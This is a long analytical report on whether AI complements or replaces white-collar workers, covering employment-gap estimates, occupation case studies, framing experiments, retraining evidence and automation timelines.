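In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group cofounded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It has 31.9 million, compared with a projected total of about 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

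The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This agrees with the ADP data and explains why counts of layoffs attributed to AI are so much lower.

The number of missing jobs depends heavily on which years set the trend. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He extended the steady 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and found employment about 8% short by February 2026. A trend starting in 2005 includes the financial crisis, so it is slower than one based on 2015 to 2019, an unbroken expansion. With around 32 million jobs, assuming growth half a percentage point slower lowers the estimate by about a million after six years. The two estimates also seem to cover slightly different sets of jobs.

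Even a well-measured gap doesn't show what caused it. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Others include remote work, jobs moving abroad, and an aging workforce. AI also can't have caused the start of the white-collar decline, because employment in the core office industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

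American manufacturing shows how easily this method could mislead. Factories had 3 million fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, a fall of 18%, while the overall unemployment rate averaged 4.6%, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). In 2006, a comparison of factory employment with its earlier trend would have shown millions of missing jobs. Trade with China and offshoring had a lot to do with the loss, but the comparison would have looked the same if robots had caused it.

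Levanon's best argument that AI caused the shortfall is that it is about 8% in each of information, finance and professional services, and keeps widening. Technology companies, which are often blamed for overhiring, account for less than a tenth of it. Output in these industries also kept growing while employment stalled, so each worker is producing more. AI would have that effect, and the growth in output makes a slump in demand a less likely explanation. But ordinary software, offshoring or firms working their staff harder could also raise output per worker.

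The manufacturing case is also a warning for anyone who is reassured by national figures. The economy recovered, and factory employment never did.

### Four occupations

Both sides of the argument cite particular occupations, and the optimists' favorite is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. In 2025 American radiology programs offered a record 1,208 training positions, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress.

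This refutes the 2016 forecast, but it doesn't show that AI raised the demand for radiologists. Older patients need more scans, and the number of training places limits how many radiologists can enter the field, so their pay might have risen as much without AI. Radiologists also need a license, and reading scans is only part of their job.

Entry-level postings for software developers fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers jumped, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*). The four years start near the height of the post-pandemic hiring boom, which exaggerates the fall. A 2022 change in US tax law also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development right away, which may have discouraged them from hiring developers.

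The tax change can't explain the whole Stanford result, because the gap for young workers barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. It may still explain part of what happened to developers, and several other things happened to the industry at the same time. With that caution, developers are a reasonable example of AI complementing experienced people and substituting for beginners.

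Customer service representatives have the worst recent employment record among large occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026). Customer service representatives were among those with the largest losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young workers' employment has fallen in customer support, among other occupations.

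Customer support also has one of the best productivity trials, in which an AI assistant helped agents resolve 14% more issues an hour and helped novices most. Customers mostly contact a company when something has gone wrong, so faster service probably doesn't lead to many more inquiries. When demand is inelastic, the theory predicts that higher productivity will reduce employment, which is consistent with the trial result and the fall in customer support jobs. But companies have also been moving call centers abroad and customers onto websites for decades, and in Denmark Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI on customer support staff.

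Translators have competed with AI the longest. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labor markets in the United States and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that machine translation kept about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. Comparing local markets is better than extending a national trend because the places compared went through the same recession and pandemic.

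Most of that period came before ChatGPT, when machine translation was much worse. Demand for freelance translation has fallen since then, which suggests that the effect has grown. Many clients also accept a translation that is merely adequate.

What AI can do explains little of the difference among the four occupations. AI reads many scans very well and translates very well, yet radiologists are scarce and translators are losing clients. The outcome seems to depend more on whether a client can legally and comfortably skip the person, how much more of the service people want when it gets cheaper, and how much of the job lies outside the task that AI does. Radiologists and call center workers differ in all of these ways, so officials who cite radiologists to reassure call center workers are making a weak comparison.

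### What survives of the claim

The records support the claim that AI had not replaced workers on a large scale across the economy by mid-2026, but not the claim that it complements them. Complementing workers would mean raising demand for their labor, and none of these studies finds that AI has done so nationally. The Danish estimates are centered on zero, and the American estimates lean slightly toward fewer job postings and more job loss. For now, the government's claim that AI complements Americans' work mostly describes the absence of harm.

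The evidence that AI complements workers is strongest for experienced workers. They have kept their jobs in exposed occupations, and there are signs of small gains in employment and pay where experience is most valuable. But the main Stanford result for them is that exposure made little difference, so the evidence supports little more than a possible slight benefit for some of them.

AI does not appear to complement people entering exposed occupations in the United States. Employers are hiring fewer of them, although trials in which novices gain the most from AI might suggest that demand for beginners would rise. AI may not be the main cause of the decline, but even then there is no sign that it is raising demand for beginners enough to offset the other causes.

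The closest thing to a counterexample comes from Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. More ambitious people may have been more likely both to try chatbots and to change occupation. The result suggests that AI can help some workers move into new occupations and earn more, but these people already had jobs, so it isn't evidence that AI helps graduates find a first job.

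## How the framing changes beliefs and choices

The payroll evidence only weakly supports the claim that AI complements workers, but people may still act on it. A student who believes it may train for an occupation that is hiring fewer beginners, a voter may see less need for unemployment insurance, and a manager may buy software sooner. Researchers have tested several such decisions in experiments that randomly varied what people were told about automation. Most of the experiments tested warnings, and the few that tested reassurance used messages that were similar to the official claim but not the same.

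### What people already believe

Much of the public expects AI to replace people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years and 24% expected it to increase it. Battiston and colleagues call people "overly pessimistic", but this is hard to justify because nobody knew what would happen.

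People worry less about their own jobs than about everyone else's. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about losing their own job within five years. The two worries were weakly related. Worry about one's own job depended mostly on the kind of job, while in the United States worry about the economy was closely tied to political views. *What is Work For?* (2026) also found that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. In its survey, 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers were concerned that AI would replace their job over the next ten years.

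Survey wording can change reported concern a lot. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analyzes answers given by more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and attributes a 2018 peak in concern to a probable change in how the survey framed the question.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues ran the study that most directly examines the complement claim. In November 2023 they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would complement or replace workers, whether it would raise or lower wages, and whether companies would hire more or fewer people. They then used latent class analysis to group respondents by patterns in their answers. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups: "complementers", who think AI will enhance what people can do; "substituters", who think it will replace them; skeptics, who doubt it will do much; and people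 who are unsure.

Substituters are more likely than others to favor limits on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers prefer retraining, education and social insurance, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues describe this as a choice between delaying job losses and helping workers adapt. These preferences mostly fit the beliefs behind them. Limits on immigration don't stop software from replacing workers, but people who expect fewer jobs may want fewer competitors for the ones that remain.

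The political divide between these beliefs is less clear. Northeastern University reports that complementers lean liberal and substituters lean conservative. But in the parliamentary speeches from 33 countries, left-wing parties were the ones that mostly called AI a threat, and in 2019 Arntz and colleagues found left-wing Americans more worried about unemployment than right-wing ones. These studies cover different years, countries and questions, and Magistro says attitudes are still changing.

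Respondents from all parties ranked retraining first, ahead of regulation and a stronger safety net. But Magistro points out that "retraining" could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. Teaching people to use AI makes sense if AI complements workers, and preparing them for other work makes sense if AI replaces them. Complementers and substituters can therefore both support retraining but expect different things from it.

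Canadian local politicians are more optimistic about AI than the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 of these politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often saw AI as complementing workers and favored long-term policies, while the constituents were more likely to see it as a substitute and preferred protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' make-up.

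This is some of the best evidence that politicians who say AI will complement workers believe it. But sincere politicians can be wrong, and they may treat a request for protection as a misunderstanding that better communication would fix. The politicians from places where earlier automation had been widespread were more skeptical about the technology's economic benefits. Watching a local factory replace its workers may have changed their minds, though such places may also elect different kinds of people.

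### Reassuring people

Arntz and colleagues ran the clearest test of a reassuring message about jobs. They told one randomly chosen group that digital technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make a company more competitive. They cited Graetz and Michaels' study of 17 advanced economies, which found that industrial robots had not significantly reduced hours worked. Another group read that robots had reduced the share of work done by less qualified people. A control group read neither text.

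The reassuring text reduced worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 56% of its readers were less worried than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The text about less qualified workers had little effect, probably because around nine in ten respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally.

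The reassuring text's effect on policy views depended on what people already believed about technology. After reading it, optimists wanted less government intervention, while people with neutral views wanted slightly more. Pessimists did not change their policy views, even though worry about unemployment fell mainly among them.

Arntz and colleagues see the text as scientific information that corrects a one-sided public debate. They worded it cautiously, and it fairly summarized the research at the time. But Graetz and Michaels studied the past effects of robots, while the survey asked about the future effects of technology. A reader who worried less about AI because robots hadn't reduced working hours was treating a finding about the past as a prediction.

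Battiston and colleagues wrote three statements by a fictional politician and assigned each respondent to one statement or to the control group. The optimistic statement forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one forecast fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents had to answer questions about what they had read before continuing.

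The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the control group, where 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

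The optimistic statement is the closest in these experiments to the White House's claim that AI will complement Americans' work. It reduced support for intervention from 64% to about 61%, entirely among people who had started out pessimistic. The pessimistic statement raised support by more than twice as much. Both statements combined a forecast about jobs with a policy promise, so we can't tell whether people responded to the forecast or the promise.

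The statements had less effect on people's support for particular policies. All three slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, even the optimistic one, which made people less likely to want intervention in general. Perhaps any speech about AI and jobs reminds people of policies they already liked.

The effects on policy views had also disappeared when Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents a couple of months later. By contrast, the effects on beliefs that Arntz and colleagues found were still there when they resurveyed their respondents. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that information has longer-lasting effects than messages that only bring a subject to mind. They also point out that Donald Trump won the US election and Germany's government collapsed between their two surveys. A finding from a named study may be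 easier to remember than a politician's assurance. If so, a slogan without evidence, like the one in the White House plan, would need a lot of repetition to have a lasting effect.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement* (Scartascini, 2025) is a registered Inter-American Development Bank experiment with 4,147 people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. Some would read a headline warning that automation could eliminate up to 60% of jobs. Others would read that the change would be gradual, with only 5% of tasks automatable and no effects for at least a decade, or that AI would eliminate "pointless" jobs and free people for more meaningful work. A control group would read no headline. Everyone would then choose between making companies keep their workers, taxing people with jobs to support those without, and leaving the labor market alone. The registry entry gives no results.

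The headline about pointless jobs is close to what many employers say, so its effect would be especially useful to know. For now, the best guide is another of the bank's experiments, on attitudes to trade in 18 Latin American countries. *How Employment Framing Affects Trade Preferences* (Rodríguez Chatruc, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that messages in favor of trade raised support only when people understood them to mean more jobs. Messages against trade reduced support even when they mentioned compensation for people who lose out. If attitudes to AI work the same way, "AI will augment your work" will win support mainly from people who take it to mean more jobs, the interpretation with the least evidence behind it.

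### Warning people

In several experiments, researchers told workers how much risk they face. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Golin and Rauh then told some of them the average risk that people in the same occupation had reported in 2020. This was bad news for people who had guessed lower and good news for those who had guessed higher.

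People who got bad news wanted higher taxes and a larger universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Among those who learned of a risk at least 50 points higher than their own guess, the preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points and the preferred basic income more than doubled. They were more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Bad news also made people less likely to say they would vote.

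Good news had much weaker effects on most outcomes, but it reduced support for government-funded retraining. A government that reassures workers that AI will complement them may therefore weaken support for the retraining it promises.

The numbers in this experiment were averages of other workers' fears, not forecasts. The researchers nevertheless told some respondents that the numbers came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford. Golin and Rauh say they were not defending the figures and used them only to change people's beliefs. Their results show how people respond when they think their risk is higher, whether or not it is.

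German workers responded differently to information about their jobs. In 2022, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 people and told some of them what share of their occupation's core tasks computers or computer-controlled machines could already do (*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, 2023). The figures came from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. On average, people had underestimated the share, and those in the most automatable occupations had underestimated it most.

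Among workers in highly automatable occupations, those who did not see the figure put their chance of taking further training at 37.6% on average. Seeing it raised that average by 4.6 points, and raised the stated chance of retraining for a different career by 5.2 points. It made almost no difference to training plans in occupations that were hard to automate, so workers in highly automatable occupations became about as willing to train as everyone else.

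Golin and Rauh found no effect on retraining, perhaps because they told people their probability of losing their job, which may sound like something a worker can't change. People who learn what share of their tasks a machine can do may instead expect their job to change, and a course might help with that. German law also subsidizes training, sometimes in full, for people whose occupations technology can replace. Even so, when Lergetporer and colleagues asked why people don't train, about 45% mentioned money and about 45% a lack of employer support. The information about tasks did not change these answers.

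How a message describes the losses also matters. Lergetporer and colleagues report that an experiment by Jeffrey (2021) showed that support for redistribution can rise when people are prompted to think that automation may cause unfair disruption. The Senate minority report on the "Big Tech Oligarchs" takes a similar approach by blaming corporations for the job losses it predicts.

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people care more about a threat that is close. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that, according to experts, AI could replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing. Each of these groups saw a different date for this: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date.

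The dates barely changed respondents' views on retraining, universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

A general warning may fail because it doesn't change what people think about their own occupation. Golin and Rauh give this explanation for an experiment by Ladreit (2022), in which information about the whole economy changed people's views of automation in general but not their policy preferences. The pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues wrote increased support for intervention, but only briefly.

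People who read in a survey that AI could take over a wide range of professions within two years did not panic, and they did not demand much either. This should reassure officials who soften their forecasts to avoid alarming the public. It suggests that a government could admit it doesn't know whether AI will complement workers without causing much alarm. But the same warning would be more frightening from a finance minister than in a survey, and stock markets have fallen after the publication of a hypothetical scenario.

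### Employers and managers

Workers don't always believe their employer is adopting AI to help them. For *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026) asked 1,294 desk workers in the United States, Canada and Britain in January 2026 why their organization was adopting AI. About 62% thought the aim was to augment employees, and 34% thought it was to automate work and cut costs. Among senior leaders, 81% thought the aim was augmentation, compared with 53% of staff without management duties. Only 44% of respondents said their organization had formally announced any plans for AI, so many were guessing at its aims.

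De Neve and colleagues argue that companies that choose augmentation will do better in the long run, because staff who expect to be replaced resist the tools, do worse work or leave. Employees who suspected their employer of pursuing automation were more likely to feel forced to use AI and to produce poor AI-generated work. This is a correlation, and bad management may cause both the distrust and the poor work. One survey also can't test the prediction about long-run performance.

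They also say augmentation requires a credible commitment to existing employees, but this can include "respectful right-sizing through natural attrition rather than layoffs". So a company could follow their augmentation strategy and still employ fewer people each year.

Experiments can also test companies' intentions. For *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar emailed every licensed tax advisor in Germany, at more than 80,000 addresses, and received 1,736 usable responses. They asked the advisors how much of the work in four tax occupations could be automated. Then they showed randomly chosen groups the estimates of the Federal Employment Agency's research institute, which were 100% of core tasks for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors.

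Almost all the advisors had guessed too low. Among those who saw all four estimates, the average guess rose by 13 percentage points for clerks and by 9 for tax advisors. They also expected higher revenue and profits, but hardly any extra wage growth. They were more likely to plan staff training, and they expected new tasks in legal technology, compliance and working with AI.

Employers who learned that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Brüll and colleagues also linked the survey to records from Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies these firms posted. These findings favor the complement claim and reinforce the warning that an exposure score doesn't measure job losses.

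German tax advice is an unusually favorable case, though. Staff have been in short supply for years, and a legal fee schedule largely fixes prices, so a firm that saves time can earn more by taking on more clients. Employers also expected to keep most of the gains. Firms that already regularly used AI planned fewer dismissals but also fewer hires, the same pattern as in the American payroll data.

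Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, ran a larger test of messages in November 2025, with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Beforehand, more than half expected AI to augment labor and only 13% expected it to displace labor. Each manager then watched a two-minute video that presented evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

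The video about displacement made managers less willing to adopt or recommend AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the one in two expected if it had no effect. This supports officials' concern that talk of job losses slows adoption.

But the same managers became less inclined to hire, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was larger among those who had been planning to expand their teams. If they had taken the video as advice to replace people, they would have wanted more AI and fewer staff. Merritt and colleagues think the managers preferred to leave things as they were. A union that publicizes displacement to protect jobs might therefore both slow AI adoption and discourage hiring.

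The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers were already enthusiastic. But it made managers more willing to recommend AI where their teams used it little or their executives supported it less. More reassurance would therefore probably do little to persuade the typical manager. A claim can change beliefs most when the audience doesn't already accept it, which also explains why the reassuring text by Arntz and colleagues reduced worry about unemployment mainly among pessimists.

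### From survey answers to decisions

Nearly all these results concern what people said within minutes of reading or watching something. When researchers also observed behavior, the effects were smaller or absent. About 43% of the people surveyed by Battiston and colleagues said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they had the link. German workers who learned how automatable their jobs were said they were more likely to train, but they asked for information about courses and funding at the same rate as the control group. Lergetporer and colleagues report that the reassuring text used by Arntz and colleagues did not change how much of their possible lottery winnings people gave to charities.

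The messages may still matter in practice despite the null result on behavior. Few people sign up for a course the day they learn something new about their job, and political parties respond to opinion polls as well as to petitions. But a five-point rise in stated willingness to train does not show that five more people in every hundred will train.

The experiments may also underestimate the effect of years of repetition. People in the control groups had already been hearing about AI and jobs, so the comparison measures the effect of one more message. Suppose reassurance from governments and employers had already lowered support for intervention from 70% to 64% (the 70% is invented). An experiment that started at 64% would not capture that fall. Workers also encounter the message in product names, training sessions and meetings with their manager, which might influence them more than a paragraph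 in a survey.

Repetition could also have less effect than the experiments suggest. In a survey, researchers make sure that people read the message, and nobody contradicts it. Outside the survey, a worker might hear on the same day that AI will complement people and that a large company is cutting jobs because of AI. Some people will discount the message because they know what their employer or government stands to gain from it.

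Reassurance about jobs can make people somewhat less worried and reduce their support for government action. That reduction came from people who were already optimistic in the experiment by Arntz and colleagues, but from pessimists in the one by Battiston and colleagues, so it is unclear who is most easily persuaded. None of the experiments showed that reassurance makes workers less likely to train. None gave people only the official claim that AI complements workers, or compared it with the claims that AI will or should complement them, so nobody knows whether people notice the difference between a description, a forecast and a demand.

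Most of these experiments also studied adults who were working or looking for work, and none focused on students choosing a career. The payroll data suggest that young people entering exposed occupations have the most to lose if they believe the message and it is wrong. An experienced analyst who believes it will probably keep the job for now, but a student may spend four years and a lot of money preparing for an entry-level job that few companies still advertise.

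## Whether preparations match the possible size of the change

Governments have prepared for AI mostly by offering training, which helps people who lose their jobs if they can find other work, but does little if there are too few jobs to train for. American proposals multiplied in the 2026 election year, but by June they still amounted to "a soup, not a plan", according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a survey of state and federal ideas.

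### What was in place by late 2026

The table covers the main measures in the United States and a few from three other countries. The last column shows which measures help only if AI mostly complements workers.

| Country | Measure | Scale or status | Helps only if AI mostly complements workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Retraining under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) | About $2.9 billion a year in the main grants to states | Yes |
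| United States | AI literacy campaign and retraining pilots | Literacy framework published in February 2026 | Yes |
| United States | AI Workforce Hub, to track AI's effect on jobs | Due in January 2026, still in preparation in June | No, it could give early warning |
| United States | Layoff notices | Large employers give 60 days' notice, and New York State asks them whether automation played a part | No, but it misses jobs that employers never fill |
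| United States | Unemployment insurance | Up to 26 weeks in most states | No, but it runs out quickly |
| United States | State limits on replacing people | Illinois bars AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals | No, but it covers few jobs |
| United States | New York's FutureWorks Commission | Asked to recommend ways to protect workers' economic security | No, if it plans for both outcomes |
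| Britain | AI training | Goal of 10 million workers by 2030 | Yes |
| Britain | Contribution-based jobseeker's allowance | Under £100 a week for up to six months | No, but it is small and short |
| Singapore | SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support | Up to S$6,000 over six months, since April 2025 | No, but it is short |
| Denmark | Unemployment insurance alongside training and job-search help | Up to two years | No, though it also ends |

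Much of the new activity is training, and the income support is mostly older and temporary. Denmark's system is the most generous of the four, and people who write about AI policy often recommend it. Employers there can hire and fire fairly easily, and the state pays benefits and helps people find new work. But the benefits last two years, on the assumption that people will have a job to go to by then.

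American unemployment insurance has a more immediate gap. It pays people who have lost a job and have a recent record of earnings, so a graduate whom nobody hires gets nothing. If AI is causing losses at all, the payroll data suggest that they are falling first on people in this position. Layoff notices also miss people who were never hired. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make employers disclose layoffs related to AI, and several states have similar bills. These bills would produce better data than Challenger's count but would still miss those people.

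Legislators in other states have proposed going further. New Jersey legislators have introduced the most bills for a "right to retraining", and New York legislators want to tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies. Brookings lists these as proposals, and a worker who lost a job in 2026 couldn't have claimed anything under them.

### How well retraining works

The United States has run federal retraining programs since the early 1960s. In *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, Jacobs (2025) reviews evaluations of several of these programs and recommends skepticism.

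The National JTPA Study, which ran from 1987 to 1992, randomly assigned applicants to a program for disadvantaged workers. Jacobs reports no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, but the study's published results showed modest earnings gains for adults and none for young people. A later randomized study of the Workforce Investment Act, WIOA's predecessor, found that one-on-one job counseling raised employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect on either within 30 months.

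Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest precedent for helping people who lose their jobs to a large economic change. It paid for longer training and income support for people who lost jobs to imports, and stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022. Evaluators compared its participants with similar people who had lost jobs but didn't take part. Participants were less likely to be working in the first couple of years, as expected, since many were in class. Four years after losing their jobs, they were still working less and earning slightly less than the others. Participants weren't randomly assigned, and they may have had worse prospects to begin with.

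Newer evidence on workers exposed to AI is more encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who asked for help but received only job-search assistance. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 by 2022–2024. These trainees were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview published by Harvard (2025), so the study covers the clerical workers people worry about most.

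Most of the gain came from moving into occupations that are less exposed to AI, and a smaller part from learning to work with it. In an earlier version of the study, Hyman and colleagues estimated that workers in 25 to 40% of occupations earn more after moving into more AI-intensive work. They also found lower returns for people who aimed their training at such work. The literacy campaigns teach people to use AI in the hope that it will complement them, but for most trainees in the study, moving into less exposed work paid better.

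The large gains also date from years when employers were desperate for staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate may count for more when firms have to hire people they would normally pass over. If so, training would help less during a wave of layoffs, when many people would take the same courses and employers would be choosier.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about occupations, but the two studies measure different things. It uses more than 23 million WIOA participation records from 2017 to 2023, about 3.3 million a year, and finds that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation and that many went back to their old field. Where pay improved, part of the gain may have been recovery from an unusually bad year. The study scores jobs by how routine they are, an older measure that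 misses much of what language models can do, and it includes people who only got help with a job search.

Jacobs points to another problem, which better programs wouldn't solve. Private courses designed with employers in a particular industry have an excellent record, but they may only change who gets the good jobs. If a hospital has 50 openings and trains 50 former clerks to fill them, the clerks gain and 50 other applicants lose. That doesn't help the country much if the number of openings is falling.

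### Who could adapt to losing a job

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, two researchers at GovAI, tried to find out who would cope worst. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations covering about 96% of the US workforce. They averaged four measures with equal weight:

- the typical worker's savings, excluding homes, businesses and cars and after subtracting unsecured debts;
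- how similar the job's skills are to those of other occupations, especially growing ones;
- how many jobs there are per square mile where these workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They then ranked the occupations, so that a score of 14 means higher adaptive capacity than 14% of US workers.

About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as marketing managers and financial analysts, and 4.5 million are in the middle. The other 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. They include many of the country's 2.5 million general office clerks, who score 22 on this measure, and 1.7 million secretaries, who score 14. These vulnerable jobs are most common in college towns and state capitals, where universities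 and government offices employ many administrators. Their share of local jobs ranges from 6.9% in the area with the highest share to 2.9% in San Jose.

These estimates are useful for deciding whom to help first, and 6.1 million people is a small enough group for a serious program. But current funding is not enough. If the states spent all $2.9 billion of their main retraining grants on this group, each person would get less than $500.

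The figure of 26.5 million counts people who could cope with losing a job in an otherwise normal economy. Manning and Aguirre warn that historical patterns may not hold if AI reshapes the economy, and that AI could make transferable skills redundant everywhere at once. Their measure of skills also relies on official job projections to 2034, which would be wrong in that case. Savings would still help until they ran out.

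The index also leaves out people who haven't started work, the group the payroll data give most reason to worry about. An occupation scores higher if few of its workers are over 55, and a separate version of the index accounts for workers under 25.

### How soon it could happen

Forecasts of when AI could do most work differ by more than a decade. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

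Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. They calculated that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their own model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They published quickly and said the modeling might contain errors. The self-reported gains behind one of their methods may also be too high.

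The group's forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Progress then sped up more than they expected in 2026.

Ege Erdil, who cofounded a start-up that aims to automate work, expects full automation to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in which Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He still gave about a 20% chance of AI improving so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both thought the difference was modest and that society needs a plan either way.

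Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for example, has to change its procedures, insurance and training before it can use an AI that is able to do the work. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

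Lifland and colleagues are predicting what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues are mostly predicting how quickly organizations will use it, so both could be right. AI could become able to do all office work in 2028 and still have replaced only some office workers by 2035. But the argument for slow adoption is weaker for new companies, which have no old procedures to change and can take customers from companies that do.

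Everyone in this debate expects some change. Kapoor and colleagues want dramatic institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Anyone who finds their view the most convincing has good reason to want unemployment insurance that works.

The speed of adoption matters even if everyone agrees on where it ends. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy that automates a fixed share of work either slowly or quickly. On the slow path, it takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption, and on the fast path 4.4 years. People who lose jobs join a queue for retraining, and the number who finish each year is

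Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people finish when there is no congestion.

As an invented example, suppose a retraining system can handle a million people a year, and retraining takes a year when there is no queue. With 200,000 people in the system, about 181,000 finish each year, and they take 1.1 years on average. With 3 million, about 950,000 finish each year, and they take 3.2 years on average. Some people give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one.

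In this model, the speed of change causes the job loss, whereas Sonderling treated the two as separate challenges. Each worker in the queue also delays the others, and the company automating the job doesn't pay for the earnings they lose. At the busiest point, one more displaced worker costs the others about 1.3 years of average earnings in total.

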